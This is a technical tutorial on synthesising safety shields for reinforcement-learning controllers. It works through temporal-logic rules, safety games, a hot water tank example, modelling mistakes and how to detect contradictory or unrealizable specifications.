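# Safety shields for learned controllers and handling contradictory specifications

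## What a safety shield is and why requirements can contradict each other

A safety shield is a component that sits between a learned controller and the plant it runs, and lets through only actions that leave the plant able to stay safe. A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. It might set the valves of a water tank, run the pump in a mine, or choose routes for trains through a station. Engineers cannot establish that such a program is safe by reading it, because its behaviour depends on a mass of trained numbers. A shield is small by comparison, and a synthesis tool computes it from a formal model of the plant and a list of safety rules. The computation amounts to a proof that, if the model is right, the plant never breaks the rules, whatever the learned controller proposes.

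The proof exists only if some controller could follow all the rules at once in every situation the model allows. Rules that look sensible individually quite often don't meet this condition.

### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with penalties

Most learned controllers in this field are trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each time step, the controller (called the "agent" in the literature) observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment is everything the controller does not decide itself. It then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. For a controller that manages a water tank, the state might be the water level and the inflow, the action might be a valve setting, and the reward might be the money saved on pumping.

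The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define it as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a function giving the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, however the plant got there. Training searches for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state, with the highest expected return

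$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the start the controller does not know the probabilities. It has to explore, that is, try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict.

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever such a controller does harm usually reduces harm but doesn't guarantee safety. The controller has to incur penalties to learn from them, so the tank overflows a few times during training. Even after training, a policy that maximizes expected reward can accept a risk of overflow if the gain is large enough. Suppose an overflow loses 100 points, and running the tank close to the brim gains 0.5 points an hour with a one-in-a-thousand hourly risk of overflow. The expected penalty is 0.1 points an hour, so the policy with the highest expected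 reward runs the tank close to the brim. A larger penalty lowers the level of risk that is worth taking, but training may not find the best policy anyway.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, contains two small demonstrations with simulated delivery drones. In both, the drones were trained with a penalty for unsafe behaviour. In the first, a second drone actively tried to cause a collision. The unshielded learner eventually learned to avoid it after a series of violations, while the shielded learner had no violations and converged in a fraction of the time. In the second, wind sometimes pushed the drone off course near buildings. Despite the penalty, the unshielded learner settled on the shortest and narrowest path, which had a relatively high risk of hitting a building.

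### Always, next and eventually

A synthesis tool needs the safety rules in a form it can calculate with, and rules about plants are mostly rules about time. The usual notation is linear temporal logic (LTL). It takes plain statements that are true or false at a given step, such as "the pump is on", and adds operators that place them in time. Three operators are enough to follow most of the subject:

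- **Always**, written $G$ for "globally": the level in the tank never falls below one litre, $G(\text{level}\geq 1)$.
- **Next**, written $X$: whenever there is methane in the mine, the pump is off at the next step, $G(\text{methane}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump})$.
- **Eventually**, written $F$ for "finally": every train that requests a route gets it in the end, $G(\text{request}\rightarrow F\,\text{grant})$.

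The operators nest. "Whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" becomes, with one step per second, $G((\neg\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open}))$.

The tank rule is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. The train rule is a liveness property, which means that something good eventually happens. This difference matters a great deal to a shield. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines both terms precisely. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "Every request gets an answer within five steps" is therefore a safety property, even though it sounds like a promise of something good, because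 once five steps pass without an answer, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

For a safety property, there is a last moment at which an intervention still helps, and a shield can act by then. Liveness has no such moment, because a train that has waited an hour may still get its route in the next minute, and a shield that steps in now may have stepped in too early. A shield can more easily keep the good outcome possible. The drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* should eventually arrive, and a shield can at least stop it from draining its battery on the way.

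### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. In each of infinitely many rounds, the environment picks the inputs (such as whether the water is high or methane is present), and then the controller picks the outputs (such as whether the pump is on). The controller wins if the whole infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. A strategy fixes the controller's output for every possible history of the game so far, and it is a winning strategy if the controller wins against every sequence of inputs. Modelling the environment as an opponent means that the guarantee must hold for everything the environment could do.

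A specification is *realizable* if the controller has a winning strategy in this game, and unrealizable otherwise. In the sense useful to engineers, requirements contradict each other when no controller can meet them all together in every situation the environment can produce.

The mine pump, a standard test case, shows how this differs from an ordinary logical contradiction. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, write its two main rules as

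$$G(\text{highwater}\rightarrow X\,\text{pump})\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(\text{methane}\rightarrow X\,\neg\text{pump}).$$

A mine pump must run after high water, or the mine floods, and must stay off after methane, or the gas may explode. The two rules are logically compatible, since a dry mine without gas satisfies both forever. But in a game against the environment, no controller can guarantee both, because the environment can produce high water and methane in the same step. Together the rules imply $G\,\neg(\text{highwater}\wedge\text{methane})$, which constrains the mine rather than the pump. *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, by Abadi, Lamport and Wolper, describes this as the subtle danger in specifying such systems, because the specification ends up prescribing the behaviour of something outside the implementor's control. According to the paper, a set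 of safety properties is unrealizable exactly when it constrains the environment.

The usual remedy is to split the specification into assumptions about the environment and guarantees that the controller must give whenever those assumptions hold. Georgescu and colleagues add the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, which makes the specification realizable. The controller can now win by turning the pump off when there is methane, on when the water is high, and off otherwise. A shield built from the same game is more permissive than this strategy. When the water is low and the air is clean, either pump setting is safe, so the shield leaves the choice to the learned controller, which can then pump while electricity is cheap.

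Winning usually requires looking ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge, so blocking only the action that takes it over would be useless. A shield therefore permits an action only if a winning strategy still exists afterwards. The states where one exists form the winning region, which we compute in the next section. Abadi and colleagues showed that in games of this kind, one side always has a winning strategy, for any specification one could naturally write in temporal logic. So if no controller can meet the requirements, the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller, and an engineer can ask to see it.

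### Where the idea came from

In 1957, Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem, which is to find a circuit that satisfies a given logical specification of inputs and outputs for every possible input. J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it in 1969 by treating it as a game. As Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, their method worked only in principle, because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the complexity of one of its steps. Temporal logic reduced the complexity. In *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, Pnueli and Rosner (1989) addressed the problem for LTL specifications. Two earlier attempts had checked only whether some run satisfies the formula and had not treated the environment as an adversary. Synthesis still took doubly exponential time in the worst case, which put many practitioners off. Much of the later progress came from restricting the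 logic. The 2011 paper on reactive(1) designs treats a fragment called GR(1), whose games can be solved in a number of symbolic steps quadratic in the number of states. Its method produced a controller for an industrial bus, the wiring that components on a chip share.

Control engineers had meanwhile arrived at a similar idea in a different way. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, modelled a plant as a generator of events, only some of which a supervisor can prevent. The supervisor can disable events but cannot order them, and it should disable as few as possible, since a supervisor that disables everything is useless even though it is often safe. Shields inherited this idea almost unchanged. Ramadge and Wonham's work was poorly received. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall a journal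 reviewer's verdict that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

A third line of work began with factories where people were afraid to change the control software. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a process improvement that worked on a pilot plant but never reached production, because the technician who had written the control code was gone and the last attempt to modify it had halted the process. They proposed the Simplex architecture, in which a complex new controller runs the plant and a simple, trusted one can take over. Under the switching rule in Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts any other command, even if its quality is uncertain. The Boeing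 777 uses the same principle. Its modern flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits where a second controller, based on the 747's, could keep it stable. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, demonstrated Simplex on a standard chip-manufacturing process.

Simplex leaves it to engineers to design the trusted part. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) showed how to compute it and named it a shield. The paper was concerned with hardware too complex to verify. Its main argument was that a complete specification can be as hard to write as the design itself, while a shield needs only the few properties that matter most. Its example is a traffic light controller for a highway and a farm road, which can be arbitrarily complex. The shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have green together,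 both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without both being red in between. If the controller outputs two greens, the shield turns at least one of them red within the same time step. It leaves output that breaks no rule unchanged. Older enforcement methods halted the offending program or delayed its actions until they were known to be safe, and neither works for a circuit that must produce output at every time step.

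Alshiekh and colleagues then applied shields to reinforcement learning, where a shield can act either before or after the learner chooses an action. By the time of the 2025 review, the best methods could handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more, according to the review. The review also lists the need for a reliable model as an open problem, which several 2026 papers address. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute shields from ranges of probabilities, since designers seldom know the exact values. *RECREG* (2026) learns a backup policy from data. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for simulated grid worlds.

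### When no safe action is left

A shield is itself a synthesised controller, so it can't be built if its specification is unrealizable. Suppose one rule requires every route request to be granted in the next step, and another forbids granting two crossing routes together because the trains could collide. If two trains request crossing routes in the same step, granting both breaks the second rule, and granting only one or neither breaks the first, so the shield has no action that satisfies both rules.

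Conversely, Georgescu and colleagues prove that if the specification is realizable and the environment keeps to the assumptions, the shield's set of safe actions is never empty in any state the plant can reach. Checking for contradictions is therefore part of building the shield, and it also exposes conflicts that could otherwise go unnoticed. A controller trained on penalties would meet the same two trains and drift towards whichever violation carries the smaller penalty, with no sign that the rules had clashed.

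A small change of wording can remove the conflict. If each train needs its grant only *eventually*, the controller can alternate between the two routes, provided each train clears the crossing in reasonable time. Finkbeiner solves the same problem this way for two circuits sharing a bus. Conflicts tend to arise when some rule requires action. Rules that only prohibit things seldom conflict in a plant that can stand still safely, because doing nothing satisfies them all.

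Real traffic rules can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, found an example in two of Singapore's official driving handbooks. One advises a gap of one metre when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. An autonomous vehicle behind a badly parked car in a narrow lane can pass only by breaking one of these rules. It could obey both by stopping and waiting, but then it would not complete its journey.

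Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, report that initial specifications are often unrealizable, and that a common reason is an incomplete set of assumptions about the environment. Adding the missing assumption makes the specification realizable but doesn't change how the plant behaves. The mine pump specification is realizable because it assumes that high water and methane never coincide, an assumption Georgescu and colleagues adopt "for simplicity". If the two do coincide, the shield's behaviour is undefined.

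## Writing the safety rules and computing the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their construction using a hot water tank, an example small enough to work through by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes an inlet valve, and a heater keeps the water warm. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, which the controller can't influence. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way that the learned controller has to discover.

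The tank must never overflow or run dry. Whenever the valve switches, it must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, because rapid switching wears it out. These rules can conflict with the reward. Alechina and Logan point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields* that closing the valve before the three seconds are up may save energy.

### From four formulas to six states

With one step per second, the rules are

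$$
\begin{aligned}
&G(\text{level}>0)\\
&G(\text{level}<100)\\
&G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
&G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The two longer formulas make the valve keep each new setting, closed or open, for three steps in all.

A synthesis tool translates such formulas into a safety automaton, a finite machine that reads the plant's history one step at a time and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. To check the valve rules, the machine only has to track how long the valve has had its current setting, up to three steps. That gives six states: open for one step, for two, or for three or more, and the same for closed. Switching too early leads to the error state, and so does a reading below 1 litre or above 99 from any of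 the six states.

Every safety property written in LTL has an automaton of this kind. According to Alechina and Logan, the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, as can the size of the shield and the time needed to compute it. In practice, the size depends largely on how much of the past the rules refer to. A rule such as "the level never falls below one litre" needs no memory, so its automaton has a single state besides the error state.

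### A model of the water

The link between the valve and the water level comes from the abstraction, a simplified finite model of the plant, rather than from the four formulas. The tank's abstraction has a hundred states, roughly one for each litre. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow gives the possible moves between states. Each second, the level stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre if it is closed.

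Formally, the abstraction is another safety automaton. An observer function labels every real state of the plant, here with the level rounded down to a whole litre, and the automaton reads pairs of actions and labels. It is an abstraction of the plant if no run of the real plant takes it into its error state. It must therefore allow everything the plant can do, and it may allow more.

An abstraction that includes behaviours the real system never shows makes the shield overcautious, while one that leaves out real behaviours makes it unsafe. For example, if the inlet can deliver 3 litres a second but the shield allows for only 2, the shield would let the valve open at 93 litres, and the tank could take in 9 litres over the next three seconds and overflow. Designers therefore prefer pessimistic models. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*,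 built shields for cars in a driving simulator from a model that overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking power.

The model can leave out features of the plant that are irrelevant to the rules. For the tank, these include the water temperature and the heater's energy use, even though energy use is central to the learned controller's task. In a driving experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner received the car's position and heading in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, while the shield needed only information about which side of the car had a wall within 60 pixels. In their experiment with a submarine video game, the learner worked from screen images, while the shield used the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board. The amount of computation needed to build a shield thus depends on the part of the plant that matters to safety, which may be small. Hamel-De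 le Court and colleagues prove that their shields, though computed on a finite abstraction, stay sound on the full model.

Deciding what to leave out of the model takes some knowledge of the plant. If the valve stuck in cold weather, for example, the model would need to include temperature. Someone also has to connect the model to the real sensors. TempestPy, the tool from *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, requires the user to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the abstract model. An error in that function undermines the shield just as an error in the physics would.

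### Solving the game

The tool combines the two automata into a safety game, which the controller wins if play never leaves a given set of safe states. Each state of the game pairs a state of the rule automaton with a state of the abstraction, for example "open for two steps, 57 litres". With six rule states and a hundred abstraction states, there are 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all rule violations into one error state and all behaviour outside the abstraction into one "paradise state", where the controller has won for good. These two states bring the total to 602.

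Let $F$ be the set of safe game states, and let $\delta(g,\ell,a)$ be the state that follows $g$ when the environment produces observation $\ell$ and the controller takes action $a$. The algorithm starts from all the safe states and shrinks the set:

$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{\,g\in W_i \mid \forall \ell\;\exists a:\ \delta(g,\ell,a)\in W_i\,\}.$$

Each pass removes the states in which some observation leaves the controller no action that keeps the game in the set. Removing them can make other states fail the same test, so the algorithm repeats the pass until nothing changes. It must stop because the game is finite and the set never grows. The remaining states form the winning region $W$. If the starting state is not in $W$, no shield exists.

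In the formula, the controller sees the observation before it acts, but in the tank it sets the valve first and the new level follows. A single action therefore has to work for every level that could result, and the condition becomes $\exists a\;\forall \ell$. Alechina and Logan illustrate this version with a game of three states, numbered 0 to 2, in which the agent can stay or go and only state 2 is unsafe. In state 1, the environment can move the game to state 2 whichever action the agent takes, so the first pass removes state 1. In state 0, going might lead to state 1, but staying keeps the game in state 0. The winning region is therefore state 0 alone, and the only safe action there is to stay.

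After the last pass, one more sweep through the winning region $W$ builds the shield, which is a table of the allowed actions for each state. An action is allowed if it leads back into $W$ whatever the environment does.

Solving the game takes time linear in its size, and synthesising the whole tank shield took less than a second. Rules that depend on more past states take longer. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives an algorithm for limits on how quickly a quantity may change, where the allowed actions depend on the last $k$ states. Its worst-case time is proportional to $|S|^{k+1}\cdot|A|$, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, so each extra state of history multiplies the bound by $|S|$. The limits reduce the actual running time, since a plant that can change only slowly has few possible next states.

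### Where the limits of 93 and 4 litres come from

Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres enter the tank each second and none leave, so the level rises by 6 litres. The tank overflows at 100 litres, so opening the valve is safe at 93 litres, where the level reaches at most 99, but not at 94. The shield therefore stops the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

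Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank can lose 3 litres. The level can fall to 0 if the valve closes at 3 litres, but no lower than 1 if it closes at 4. So an open valve has to stay open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

The algorithm arrives at the same limits without anyone adding up three seconds of flow. It removes these states, counting levels from 1 to 99:

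| Pass | Tank nearly empty | Tank nearly full |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1, valve closed for one or two steps | Level 98 or 99, valve open for one or two steps |
| 2 | Level 2, valve closed for one step | Level 96 or 97, valve open for one step |
| 3 | None | None |

If a tank is at level 1 and its valve has been closed for two steps, the valve must stay closed for another second. The tank may be dry by then, so the first pass removes this state. At level 2 with the valve closed for one step, the tank is safe for another second, but it may then reach the level 1 state that the first pass removed, so the next pass removes this state too. At level 3 with the valve open, closing the valve could lead to that level 2 state, so the shield blocks closing. The level 3 state remains because the controller can leave the valve open.

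The two limits apply only to switching. A valve that has been closed for three seconds may stay closed until the level falls to 1 litre, when the shield forces it open. It then has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. An open valve may stay open up to 97 litres and must close at 98. Between 4 and 93 litres, once the three seconds are up, the learned controller can switch the valve or leave it as it is.

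The lower limit is partly due to rounding. The formula requires a level above 0, while the automaton treats anything below 1 litre as empty. With exact readings, closing the valve at 3.5 litres would be safe, since the level could not fall below half a litre.

### Correctness and minimal interference

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of shields built in this way. The first, correctness, means that the shield always leaves the controller at least one action and that no rule is broken as long as the plant behaves as modelled. Play starts in the winning region, where every state has an action that leads back into the region whatever the environment does. The shield allows only such actions, so play stays in the region and the controller always has an allowed action. The shield's state includes the state of the rule automaton, which would enter its error state if a rule were broken.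 The winning region excludes that error state, so the plant can break a rule only if it has already departed from the abstraction.

Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it must. Suppose it blocks opening the valve at 94 litres. It must do this even if the real tank never takes in 2 litres a second for three seconds while nothing flows out. To show why, the proof constructs a second plant that could have produced the same history, and in which every change of level that the abstraction allows has a positive probability. The shield blocked the action because the environment could then force a violation, and since the rules are safety properties, the violation would come after finitely many steps. In the second plant, those steps have a positive probability whatever the controller does next. A shield computed from the abstraction alone cannot distinguish the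 two plants, so it has to block the action to be safe on both.

This idea is also called the maximally permissive winning strategy, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues define as one that allows every action contained in some winning strategy.

How much freedom the shield leaves the controller depends on the abstraction. Suppose an engineer models the tank in bands of 10 litres instead of single litres. A level of 79.5 litres can pass 80 within a second, so the model must allow the water to rise a whole band in each step. Three steps of inflow could then raise it three bands, so the shield would block opening the valve at 70 litres or above. It would allow closing the valve only at 30 litres or above. This shield is also minimally interfering in the theorem's sense, although it forbids most of what the finer one allows.

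### When the plant leaves the model

The game counts behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller. If the level drops by 5 litres in a second, the game moves to the paradise state, even though something has gone badly wrong. If such behaviour counted as a loss, no controller could win any game, because the environment could empty the tank at once from any state. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the controller only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice".

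This construction is reasonable for solving the game but dangerous in a running plant. Every action in the paradise state leads to a win, so a shield that follows the construction literally allows every action from then on. A single faulty reading or a burst pipe would switch off the protection without warning. The remedy is to treat entry into this state as an alarm, since it proves that the model is wrong, and to have a fallback ready. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback for any state outside the winning region, either a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or the safest action available. The predefined action seems better here because a model that has failed can't be relied on to identify the safest action. For the tank, that might mean closing the valve and calling an operator.

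### Modelling mistakes and their symptoms

Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, observe that a specification is harder to get right for synthesis than for checking an existing system. When checking an existing system, each disagreement between system and specification exposes a mistake in one of them. In synthesis there is nothing to compare the specification with, so engineers have to look for unexpected results. The number of winning states is a good first result to check.

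**The shield blocks everything.** This happens when the winning region is empty or does not contain the starting state. One cause is a model that is too coarse. If the tank is divided into only three bands, three seconds of inflow could, in the model, take the water from the lowest band past the top, and three seconds without inflow could empty the tank from the highest band. The controller could then never safely switch the valve, but it could not leave the valve alone forever either, so the algorithm would remove every state even though the real tank is easy to control. A tank that really is too small for its rules gives the same result, so the first thing to try is a finer model, which can help tell the two cases apart. If the winning region is still empty when the model is as fine as the sensors allow, the problem is probably in the rules or the assumptions.

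A milder form of this fault affects single states. In an experiment with pedestrians at a crosswalk, Cano Córdoba and colleagues found that rounding errors occasionally took the game into states with no allowed action, though the cars never broke the safety rule.

**The shield never intervenes.** If every state is winning, the rules or the model probably fail to capture the danger. Ehlers and Raman describe a controller that announces each grant one step in advance and must never promise two grants at once. The formula had one "next" operator too many, so it did not cover the first step. The analysis found no losing states, even among those where both grants were already promised. After the correction, the losing states were exactly those with two promises.

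Arithmetic can hide a danger in the same way. If a synthesis tool stores numbers in three bits and lets them wrap round, a sum of 8 becomes 0 and satisfies the rule $a+b<7$. Ehlers and Raman avoid this by using a notation in which sums never overflow. A tank model that caps the water level at 99 has a related fault. The modelled tank can never overflow, so the shield lets the valve open at any level.

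A subtler cause is putting the moves in the wrong order. Suppose the tank game lets the controller see the next level before it sets the valve. The controller can then choose "open" whenever the level falls. The abstraction rules out a falling level with an open valve, so the game moves to the paradise state and the controller wins even though the tank runs dry.

A system can exploit written assumptions in the same way. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes a system that must grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before it is granted. The system can satisfy this specification by granting nothing, because after the first request the environment must either repeat it or stop asking, and either choice breaks an assumption. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that the system be unable to falsify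 an assumption. For the tank, this means the abstraction must allow at least one next level for every combination of level and valve setting.

Two tests from Ehlers and Raman catch many of these errors. In the first, an engineer adds an unreachable goal and solves the game again. Any state that is still winning is one from which the controller can force the environment to break an assumption. The second test fixes an output permanently. In the tank, a valve stuck open must eventually cause an overflow in the worst case, and a valve stuck closed must let the tank run dry. If the tool still finds a winning strategy with the valve stuck, the specification is missing a rule or part of the physics.

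**The model leaves out a delay.** This mistake causes violations on the real plant or in a detailed simulator, typically close to the limits. It can't be detected in the game, because the shield is correct for the model. Suppose the level reading is one second old. If the valve is open and the reading is 97, the shield lets the valve stay open. But the true level may already be 99, and a second later it could be 101. To be safe with this delay, the shield would have to close the valve at any reading above 95.

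Cano Córdoba and colleagues build the worst-case delay into the game. Their shield uses the last state it received and the actions the controller has taken since, and it allows an action only if it is safe in every state the plant could have reached by now. At a simulated junction where another car might brake or accelerate at any moment, longer delays made the shield brake earlier and intervene for longer. It also switched on and off several times in a single approach, because the worst case it had prepared for often did not happen. The shields avoided a collision in every situation tested. Accounting for delay made synthesis slower. For the pedestrian crossing, it took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps, or one and a half seconds of driving.

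## Finding out whether the requirements contradict each other

If the winning region doesn't include the starting state, no shield exists, but the engineer still doesn't know which rules to change. Specifications go wrong in three ways. Some are unsatisfiable, meaning no combined behaviour of the controller and environment could meet them. Others are satisfiable but unrealizable, because the environment can prevent every behaviour that would meet them. And some are realizable only because the controller can force the environment to break its assumptions. A synthesis tool still returns a controller for this last kind, so engineers often notice the fault only when the controller runs.

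### Two requests for one resource

An arbiter is a controller that shares a resource, such as a data bus, among several users. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, use an arbiter with two processes. Process 1 requests the resource through the input $r_1$ and receives it through the output $g_1$, and process 2 does the same through $r_2$ and $g_2$. The arbiter must never grant both at once:

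$$G\,\neg(g_1\wedge g_2).$$

Adding the rules $G\,g_1$ and $G\,g_2$, which require granting the resource to each process at every step, makes the specification unsatisfiable. No assumption that the environment could keep would make it satisfiable. Testing for unsatisfiability only requires searching for one sequence of inputs and outputs that obeys all the rules, without solving a game.

Now suppose instead that the arbiter must grant each request at once:

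$$G(r_1\rightarrow g_1)\wedge G(r_2\rightarrow g_2)\wedge G\,\neg(g_1\wedge g_2).$$

These rules are satisfiable but unrealizable, like the mine pump's two rules. If both requests arrive in the same step, each of the arbiter's four possible outputs breaks a rule.

Requirements can also conflict over several steps. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (Ye and Ruess, 2024) gives the example $G(a\rightarrow X\,b)\wedge G(b\rightarrow X\,\neg b)$, where the environment controls $a$ and the controller controls $b$. If $a$ holds in two consecutive steps, the first rule requires $b$ twice in a row and the second forbids it.

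As with the trains on crossing routes, the arbiter's specification becomes realizable if each request needs its grant only eventually:

$$G(r_1\rightarrow F\,g_1)\wedge G(r_2\rightarrow F\,g_2)\wedge G\,\neg(g_1\wedge g_2).$$

The arbiter can alternate, granting process 1 at odd steps and process 2 at even steps. Every request then gets its grant in the same step or the next one, so the stricter rule $G(r_i\rightarrow(g_i\vee X\,g_i))$ is realizable too. That rule is a safety property, which a shield can enforce. With $k$ processes, the arbiter can grant each in turn, and the last of $k$ simultaneous requests waits $k-1$ steps, which is the shortest worst-case wait any arbiter can guarantee.

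The alternating arbiter also issues grants that no process requested. Kress-Gazit and Torfah compare it with an arbiter that grants only on request and favours process 1 in a tie. Both arbiters satisfy the specification, so a synthesis tool may return either. Realizability means that one system can satisfy all the requirements, but the requirements may still omit something the engineer wanted.

Requirements that use "eventually" can also conflict. Suppose an external signal $a$ determines when the arbiter's resource is available, and the arbiter must not grant anything while $a$ is off: $G(\neg a\rightarrow\neg g_1\wedge\neg g_2)$. If the environment sends even one request and keeps $a$ off forever, the arbiter cannot both obey this rule and eventually grant the request.

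### A tank that is too small

In the arbiter, one rule obviously requires what another forbids. The four rules for the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues have no such obvious contradiction. A controller can follow all four in a 100-litre tank, but no controller can if the tank is small enough.

Let the capacity be $C$ litres, with the same flows as before and levels in whole litres. The highest level at which the controller may open the valve, 93 litres in the original tank, is now $C-7$ litres. A closed valve still has to open at 1 litre. The controller can respect both limits only if

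$$1\leq C-7,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad C\geq 8.$$

With a 7-litre tank, the winning region is empty. A closed valve can leave the water at 1 litre. Keeping it closed for another second may then empty the tank, and opening it may add 6 litres and make the tank overflow. Opening the valve earlier is worse because the level starts higher, and keeping it open forever would eventually make the tank overflow.

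An 8-litre tank works. The controller opens the valve at 1 litre, and three seconds later the level is at most 7 litres. While the level is 3 litres or less, the controller keeps the valve open, and the level can reach at most 5 litres in the next second. Once the level is 4 litres or more, it closes the valve, and three seconds later at least 1 litre remains. It then waits until the level is down to 1 litre before reopening the valve.

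### What the check costs

The algorithm that computes the winning region for a shield also decides whether a set of safety rules is realizable. Liveness rules require more work. For full LTL, the leading tools translate the formula into a parity game, in which states or moves carry numbers and the winner depends on which numbers recur forever. Like the safety automaton behind a shield, this game can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the formula. If it grows as $2^{2^n}$, for example, it reaches about four billion at $n=5$. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) note in *SemML* that LTL synthesis is complete for the complexity class 2-EXPTIME, so every algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

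GR(1) avoids this cost by restricting the form of the rules. A GR(1) specification has initial conditions, safety rules that relate each step to the next, and a liveness part of the form

$$(GF\,p_1\wedge\dots\wedge GF\,p_m)\rightarrow(GF\,q_1\wedge\dots\wedge GF\,q_n).$$

$GF\,p$ means that $p$ holds again and again, forever. Each $p_i$ is an assumption about the environment, and each $q_j$ is a guarantee. For the arbiter with the availability signal $a$, the liveness part could be $GF\,a\rightarrow(GF\,\text{idle}_1\wedge GF\,\text{idle}_2)$, where $\text{idle}_i$ means that process $i$ has no unanswered request. The arbiter needs one extra bit of memory per process to record whether that process has an unanswered request.

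The algorithm of Bloem and colleagues decides such a game in $O(mnN^2)$ symbolic steps, where $N$ is the number of states and each step handles a whole set of states at once. This is polynomial in the number of states, but Ye and Ruess point out that the number of states can be exponential in the size of the specification. For example, thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion states.

Specifications of that size are easy to write. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students at Tel Aviv University through a semester of writing specifications in Spectra, a language and toolset based on GR(1). The median specification for a traffic-light controller at a junction had 31 system variables. One team reported that each check of its large specification took at least half an hour.

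### Reading a counterstrategy

When requirements are unrealizable, a tool can return a counterstrategy, which is a winning strategy for the environment. It is usually a finite machine that reads the controller's outputs and sets the next inputs. For the arbiter with the availability signal, the machine in Kress-Gazit and Torfah's survey raises $r_1$ once and then keeps every input off, whatever the arbiter does.

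For the 7-litre tank, one counterstrategy is to let 1 litre out each second while the valve is closed, and to let 2 litres in and none out each second while it is open. If the controller never opens the valve, the tank runs dry. If it does open the valve, the tank overflows, either because the controller leaves the valve open too long or because it eventually has to open it again with at least 1 litre in the tank.

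This counterstrategy has to react to the valve. A simpler diagnosis is a countertrace, a fixed sequence of inputs that defeats every controller, but Kress-Gazit and Torfah note that countertraces are hard to compute and sometimes don't exist. The 7-litre tank has none. Suppose a controller were given all future flows in advance. At 1 litre, it could keep the valve closed until a second in which a litre was about to leave, and open it in that second. The level would then rise by at most 5 litres in three seconds, to 6, and the controller could carry on as in the 8-litre tank. Every fixed sequence of flows therefore has a safe sequence of valve settings. The environment wins only because the outflow can depend on what the valve has just done. So finding safe valve settings for each of a set of recorded flows would not show that the rules are compatible.

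The most useful check at each step of a counterstrategy is whether the plant could really behave that way. If the resource behind the arbiter always becomes available again, an environment that keeps $a$ off forever is unrealistic, and the specification is missing an assumption. In the tank example, consumers may well stop drawing water just as the valve opens, so the conflict is real and either the tank or the rules must change.

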